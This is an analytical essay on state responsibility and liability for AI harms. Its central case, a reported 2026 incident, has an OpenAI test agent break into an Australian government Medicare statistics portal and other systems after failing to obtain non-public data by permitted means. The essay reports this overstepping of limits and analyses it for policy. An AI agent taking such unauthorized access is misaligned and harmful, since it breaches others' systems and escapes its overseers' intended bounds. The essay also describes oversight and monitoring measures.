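Almost all AI runs on the ground, where Article VI doesn't apply. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions such as searching websites and running programs. The agent's task was to research spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

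The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server.

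Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, and that the agent also accessed three other government systems. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, according to Daniel Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026). The company had begun to review its agents' past behaviour after they attacked several platforms during testing in July. It notified the government on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the intrusion, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard about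 it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Later that month in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. He said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

### What Australia could claim under the ordinary rules

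The intrusion was not an act of the United States under the ordinary rules of attribution. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI was exercising public authority or following official instructions, and the US government has not adopted the intrusion as its own.

Australia would also have to identify an obligation that the United States had breached, which would be difficult even if American officials had run the agent themselves. Governments disagree about whether merely entering another state's computers breaks international law. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a remote cyber operation on another state's territory is not unlawful in itself. Britain's attorney general took a similar view in 2018, while France maintains that a state's attack on French systems breaches France's sovereignty. Copying statistics also wouldn't break the separate rule against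 intervening in another country's affairs, because that rule requires coercion.

Due diligence offers a better argument, because it concerns what the American government failed to do. But the duty in *Corfu Channel* depends on what the state knew, and Australia's own published position is that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it. OpenAI itself did not know about the intrusion until August, after it had ended, and there is no sign that American officials knew earlier.

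Australia could reply that a careful government would have had rules for such tests, as *Pulp Mills* requires for polluting factories. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that simply disconnecting the computer from the internet can be enough to keep an agent from hacking other people's websites, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. But no settled rule requires governments to regulate AI testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked other platforms only in July, after the Medicare intrusion, so those attacks could not have warned the American government. The harm was also small. Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, and *Trail Smelter* concerned serious injury. A due diligence claim would therefore probably fail. A claim over a similar intrusion in 2027 would be stronger, because the American government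 could no longer say it had no warning.

### A clause modelled on Article VI

A version of Article VI for AI might read:

> Each party is internationally responsible for national activities in frontier AI, whether a government agency or a private developer conducts them, and for ensuring that they comply with this treaty. Private activities in frontier AI require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate party. These activities include training, testing and operating the most capable general-purpose models, including models the developer uses only internally.

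The last sentence has no equivalent in Article VI, but without that sentence a government could argue that it had to license only the models a company sells. The June test was internal, so a licence for public release would not have covered it.

The appropriate party in the Medicare case would be the United States on almost any test, because OpenAI is incorporated and headquartered there. If a team in London had run the agent on rented servers in Norway, incorporation would still point to the United States, but control would point to Britain and the servers to Norway. The clause would need to define "appropriate party" to avoid the disputes that have followed satellites sold in orbit.

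The clause would matter most before any agent broke into a system. In June no American law required OpenAI to obtain permission for its test. Capurso treats Article VI's duty to authorize as a duty to achieve a result, and on that view the United States would already have been in breach. Australia could prove the breach by pointing to the missing law, without proving what the agent did or what officials knew, and could demand that the United States create a licensing system. But it would be entitled to compensation only for losses caused by the lack of a licence, so it would have to show that a competent regulator would have prevented the intrusion, perhaps by requiring the isolation that Walsh recommends.

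Supervision would have to include the company's own records. OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a regulator that relied on an annual declaration would have missed it. According to Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026), in August the company introduced an automated system that raises an alarm when a model behaves suspiciously. Staff must check the alarm within 30 minutes, or the model is paused. A regulator could make such a system a condition of a licence and audit a sample of the alarms.

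The table compares Australia's position under the ordinary rules with its position under the clause, using the two main readings of Article VI.

| Question | Ordinary rules | Clause, due diligence reading | Clause, Cheng's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the United States answer for the intrusion itself? | No | No | Yes, if the intrusion broke the treaty |
| What would Australia have to prove about the government? | That it knew, or should have known, and failed to act | That it failed to license or supervise properly | Nothing |
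| Is the lack of a licensing law a breach? | No | Yes | Yes |

If Australia won on Cheng's reading, it could ask for an acknowledgement of the breach, assurances that it would not happen again, and payment for the cost of its investigation. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 suggests counting only the extra costs, not the salaries of officials Australia would have paid anyway. OpenAI has already provided some of what Australia might ask for. Kommersant reports that it apologized, offered money and technical help to protect Australia's critical infrastructure, and promised a working group with local experts. Under the clause, Australia could demand reparation from the United States as a legal right, and OpenAI's help might reduce the amount still owed.

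Albanese took his complaint to Altman, but under a rule like Article VI he would have had reason to take it to Washington. Australia still could not have taken the dispute to court without American agreement, because Article VI does not provide for a court and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could have responded with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take, in proportion to its injury, to make another state comply.

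### What the clause would leave open

The clause makes the United States answer for activities that break the treaty it belongs to, but it doesn't prohibit entering other people's computers. In the Outer Space Treaty, Article VI relies on prohibitions in other articles, such as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. If an AI treaty contained only the clause, Australia would have a claim over the missing licence but not over the intrusion.

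Negotiators could add a rule, and its wording would determine how much fault matters. If the treaty barred a party's AI systems from entering another party's government computers without consent, the June intrusion would be a breach however careful OpenAI had been. If it required reasonable care to prevent such intrusions, Australia would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's records, although the agent's lack of the usual safeguards would support Australia's case.

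Intent is a separate problem, because nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the model as having acted "of its own volition". If so, the United States could argue that the break-in was not the developer's activity. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or a tool. His account fits the Medicare case better, since OpenAI's researchers chose the task and gave the agent access to the internet. Article VI also helps because it makes states responsible for activities, and a company can carry on an activity without intending everything that happens during it. An explicit reference to unintended acts would remove the doubt.

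The general law on state responsibility does not separately require intent, although particular obligations may. Intent is a greater obstacle in criminal law. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company that deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult.

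### Laws that might count as supervision

Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state's territorial units are among its organs, so supervision by California or New York could count as supervision by the United States. The European Union also regulates American developers that put their models on its market. These are the main laws with duties that began or will begin between 2025 and 2027:

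| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | What it lacks as authorization |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (signed in 2025, in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No permission needed to train, test or release a model |
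| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | No permission needed |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (in force since August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026) | Notify the Commission of the most capable models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents | No approval needed before release; research and testing before a model reaches the market are largely exempt |

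The European rules come closest to continuing supervision, because the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But none of these laws requires a company to wait for official approval. A developer that publishes its framework and files its reports may go ahead even if the regulator thinks the framework is poor.

The reporting duties also have gaps. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare intrusion within 15 days of discovery, an American regulator would have known by 26 August, and under a 72-hour rule by 14 August. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copies statistics from a foreign government probably falls outside it. California's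 law also doesn't require the state to warn the foreign government. That would need a provision like the duty to report dangers to astronauts in Article V of the Outer Space Treaty.

State laws are also a precarious way for the United States to meet an international obligation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeded against California's law, the United States would lose some of the little supervision it has.

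### Australia's own rules

Australia plans to regulate foreign developers itself in response. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will make incident reporting mandatory, but the recommendation only tells it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027, and companies can still decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

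The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarizes a report in The Guardian, the offence could apply to a developer whose model carried out harmful actions if the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. That would avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not what it intended. The duty would resemble the due diligence that many lawyers find in Article VI, but the company would owe it under Australian law, and the United States would owe nothing.

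The planned rules target companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia. An agent running on a server abroad can enter an Australian website even if its developer has no Australian customers. Australia could make that a crime too, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country and would need the developer's home government to hand over evidence or suspects.

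## Where does the comparison with space launches fail?

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, make one of the few suggestions that governments should apply Article VI's rule to AI. They argue that governments such as China's might take more care if countries had to answer for their companies' AI systems. But they give the idea only a few sentences, in an article mostly about why nuclear controls do not suit AI, and don't consider whether the space rule suits it any better.

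Most research on borrowing rules for AI concerns nuclear technology. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply useful concepts, warn against old mistakes or make an ambitious idea thinkable. But she accepts that a policy can be transferred directly only between closely similar fields. Copying Article VI would be a direct transfer. A difference between the fields matters only if it removes something the rule needs to work.

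### What a regulator can see

Rockets are very hard to launch secretly. Satellites detect the heat of their engines, and radars and telescopes track what they leave in orbit, so other governments know about the launch and can ask which state authorized it. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can send a copy abroad without anyone noticing.

Building the most capable models is much easier to notice. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He thinks that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. He concedes that smaller data centres are much harder to find.

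Seeing a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing, but space regulators have the same problem with payloads. Nobody in the American government knew about the tardigrades on the Beresheet lander. A home regulator can demand a company's records. Foreign governments would need a way to check those records, such as repeating a sample of the declared computations on other machines. Scher says research on such methods is at an early stage.

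The comparison is much weaker once a developer publishes a model. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that little can then stop the model from spreading. Suppose a French company publishes a model, someone in Brazil strips out its safeguards, and a criminal runs it on a server in Singapore. A satellite has one operator at a time, whereas this model could have thousands. Negotiators would have to divide responsibility, with France answering for training and publishing the model and each state answering for copies run on its territory. France could not recall the copies, so its decision to allow publication would matter more than any later supervision.

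Large training sites also give regulators only a temporary advantage. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years. But new dangers are most likely to appear first in the most advanced systems, as Ball also argues, so supervising large sites would still give governments some warning.

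Pathogens are harder to monitor. A vial fits in a pocket, and a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Governments know the locations of most of the world's fifty or so laboratories with the highest level of containment. But while a developer needs a huge data centre to train a frontier model, a laboratory needs special containment only to protect its staff and neighbours. A careless laboratory can work without it, and would be less visible as a result.

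A government can hide an accident even at a known laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Attributing the accident to the state would have been easy, because the army is an organ of the state, but for years other governments could not prove what had happened.

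### How many organizations a state would have to license

Article VI suits frontier AI better than space in one respect, because there are fewer companies to oversee. Ball argues that so few firms build the most capable systems that a government could oversee them without a large new bureaucracy. In space, the American pilot for certifying novel missions alone drew nearly 40 applicants. Ball also recommends regulating the company rather than each model, since developers update their models almost weekly. Article VI fits this approach because it covers a company's activities, whatever it launches.

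The number of AI models covered grows quickly if the rule extends beyond frontier models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that firms built in 2023 and two that governments built. A treaty would need a threshold that negotiators could revise, and Article VI has never had one.

Thousands of universities, hospitals and companies work with microbes, too many for any government to supervise as closely as a rocket launch, but a treaty could be limited to the most dangerous pathogens and experiments. The United States already requires a few hundred organizations to register before they may hold certain pathogens and toxins. Its oversight of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous has depended mainly on conditions attached to federal grants, so privately funded work could escape it. A rule like Article VI's, requiring states to authorize private activity, would close that gap.

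### Data centres and laboratories have a territorial state

Another objection is that Article VI fills a gap that does not exist on Earth. No state is sovereign in orbit, but every data centre and laboratory stands on the territory of a state that can already regulate it. General international law also requires that state to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad.

The origin of Article VI does not fit this explanation well. The United States already had enough authority over AT&T and Comsat, and the Soviet Union wanted the rule because it preferred to deal with governments. Such a rule would have been similarly useful to Australia after OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare statistics portal, because the United States had no duty to Australia to license the test.

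Governments have also accepted a duty to license dangerous plants on their own soil. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each party to license its civil nuclear power stations and ban unlicensed operation. Due diligence might eventually require the same for AI, but no settled rule does. Supervision is also easier on a state's own territory, because inspectors can enter a data centre but cannot board a satellite.

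Laboratories fit the existing law better than AI developers do. An escaped virus crosses a border much as the Trail smelter's fumes did, and the International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. A duty to license dangerous work would be a useful addition. Under Cheng's rule, the state answers for a company's breach however careful its officials were. Adding that rule could do harm, because a government that had to answer for every leak would have a reason not to look for leaks. Negotiators could weaken that incentive by reducing what a state owes if it reports a leak promptly.

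### Damage that nobody could pay for

Compensation suits a damaged house, but not a disaster that costs more than the responsible state can pay or leaves nobody to make a claim. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, about three-quarters of China's annual output at the time. Launching states have seldom had to pay even for ordinary accidents.

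This objection applies to Article VII's rule on damage, but Article VI's duties begin before anything goes wrong. For a risk of human extinction from AI, those preventive duties are the only part of space law worth copying. The objection still weakens Article VI, because a government that could never pay for a catastrophe has less financial reason to supervise companies carefully.

Some AI disasters would cause more damage than one company could pay for, but not more than the industry could. A proposal published by Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. It is modeled on the American system in which insurers jointly cover the policies of an insurer that fails. Each AI company would then lose money if a rival's carelessness caused such a disaster, so it would have a reason to press for better safety across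 the industry.

Such a pool would be harder to run for biotechnology, because thousands of laboratories cannot easily watch one another. Victims might also be unable to show where an outbreak started. People still dispute whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident, and no compensation rule would help without evidence of its origin.

### The politics of 1966 and 2026

In 1966 Article VI required the United States to do little that it was not already doing. A similar rule for AI would require it to begin licensing some of its richest companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

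The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

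On 3 December the companies agreed with officials on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim" for the board committees to meet by then too.

The White House accord puts responsibility on the companies, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, praised them for "accepting responsibility". Under Article VI, by contrast, a government accepts responsibility towards other governments. If another agent entered Australia's systems, Australia could not rely on the accord, because it is not a party and the accord is not legally binding.

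Washington's position may change. The accord mentions that later laws might include its measures, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". He and Sam Altman have asked for government guardrails. In June 2026 the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to end public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The United States can therefore stop a company from offering a model, but an occasional order is very different from a licensing system.

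The history of nuclear controls gives some reason for patience. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that creating the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War. She adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones. Article VI was also the rule states could agree on, rather than the most foolproof one.

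Biotechnology companies have worked under licensing for decades, so a duty to license dangerous laboratory work would probably meet less resistance than international inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose companies' trade secrets.

### Supervising a national champion

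Article VI relies on each government to supervise its own companies. In 1966 the superpowers competed in space through government programmes and had little to gain from supervising a private firm leniently. American officials now regard AI companies as part of a competition with China, which may give them a reason to be lenient.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. His Super Intelligence Force, set up in October to coordinate federal work on AI, is charged with keeping the United States in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If such a body also licensed AI developers,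 it would have a reason to be lenient with them.

State responsibility is meant to deter that leniency, but it can do so only if other states can detect breaches and are willing to complain. Scher argues that governments have a different reason for restraint, because a superintelligent system that escaped control would destroy the country that built it along with others, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. A government that believed this would supervise its companies for its own sake. The argument does not cover smaller harms that fall mainly on foreigners, such as the intrusion in Australia, for which the United States paid nothing.

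Good supervision can also make a race more dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase the overall danger because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. An official licence might have the same effect if it made a company more confident in a system than the tests justified.

Rivalry matters less for pathogens, because a leak will usually infect the home population first. Governments therefore have a strong reason of their own to supervise laboratories, though military secrecy can outweigh it, as it did in the Soviet programme at Sverdlovsk.

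### Making the reactor operator pay

Nuclear power raised similar worries about accidents that cross borders, and governments responded with treaties that make the operator liable. The main ones are the Paris Convention of 1960, for mostly western European states, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all states. Hatz reports that researchers have examined nuclear liability law as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents.

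Suppose a faulty valve causes a reactor leak that contaminates farms in the next country, and both countries belong to the same nuclear liability convention. The farmers claim against the operator alone, even if the valve's manufacturer was careless, and do not have to prove fault. They normally sue in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and the other member countries must recognize the judgment. The operator must have insurance or similar security, and the state covers any shortfall up to the legal limit. Under the rules that most Paris Convention countries have applied since 2022, the operator's share is at least €700 million, and public funds bring the total to €1.5 billion.

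This fixes two weaknesses of state responsibility. Victims can bring claims themselves, and they can do so in a court that can order an insured defendant to pay. A farmer covered by the Liability Convention has neither advantage unless he sues under national law.

The limit on an operator's liability is the main drawback. In Japan, where the law sets no such limit, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the European total, and the operator could pay only with government support. The conventions also bind only their members. The Soviet Union had joined neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to victims abroad. Other governments could have tried a claim under the general law of state responsibility, but none did.

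The treaty's rule would suit a pathogen laboratory quite well, because one institution holds the organism. With AI it is less clear who the "operator" is, since one company may train a model, another may build a product with it, and a third may use that product.

### A strict liability bill for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, would place liability on the developer. In July 2026 it published a model bill for American states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). The bill would treat developing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and would cover companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

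These developers would be liable without fault if their model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, which could then seek a share from the others. A company that published a model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those that other people caused with modified copies.

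State responsibility can leave taxpayers to pay for a company's mistake, whereas Tsalidis's bill would make the company pay directly. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are "locked inside" a few developers' laboratories. The bill would not require them to prove negligence, although they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. It would also bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model had acted autonomously, which removes the doubt about intent that the Medicare case raised.

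The bill does not require insurance or create a public fund, so a bankrupt developer might pay very little. Its thresholds are also far too high to cover an intrusion like the one in Australia. Foreign victims could apparently sue if the model was available in the state that passed the law. But the bill's definition of critical infrastructure is limited to American infrastructure, so a blackout in Kenya would probably count only if it killed or injured enough people or destroyed enough property.

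| Question | A rule like Article VI | Nuclear liability conventions | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the harm? | The state | The operator, with public money behind it | The developers |
| Who can claim? | Another state | The victims | The victims, or the state's attorney general for penalties |
| Must the claimant prove fault? | Depends on the reading | No | No |
| Is money set aside? | No | Yes, up to a limit | No |
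| Does the activity need permission first? | Yes | Not under these conventions | No |

Ball objects to making developers pay for what customers do with their models. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as telephone service. He proposes letting developers seek certification from private bodies, under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over misuse. But he accepts that a company should probably be liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Ball and Tsalidis therefore disagree mainly about misuse by others, such as a terrorist using a public model.

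AI companies also disagree about liability. In spring 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters, such as $1 billion in property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety plans. Anthropic opposed the bill and backed one that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.
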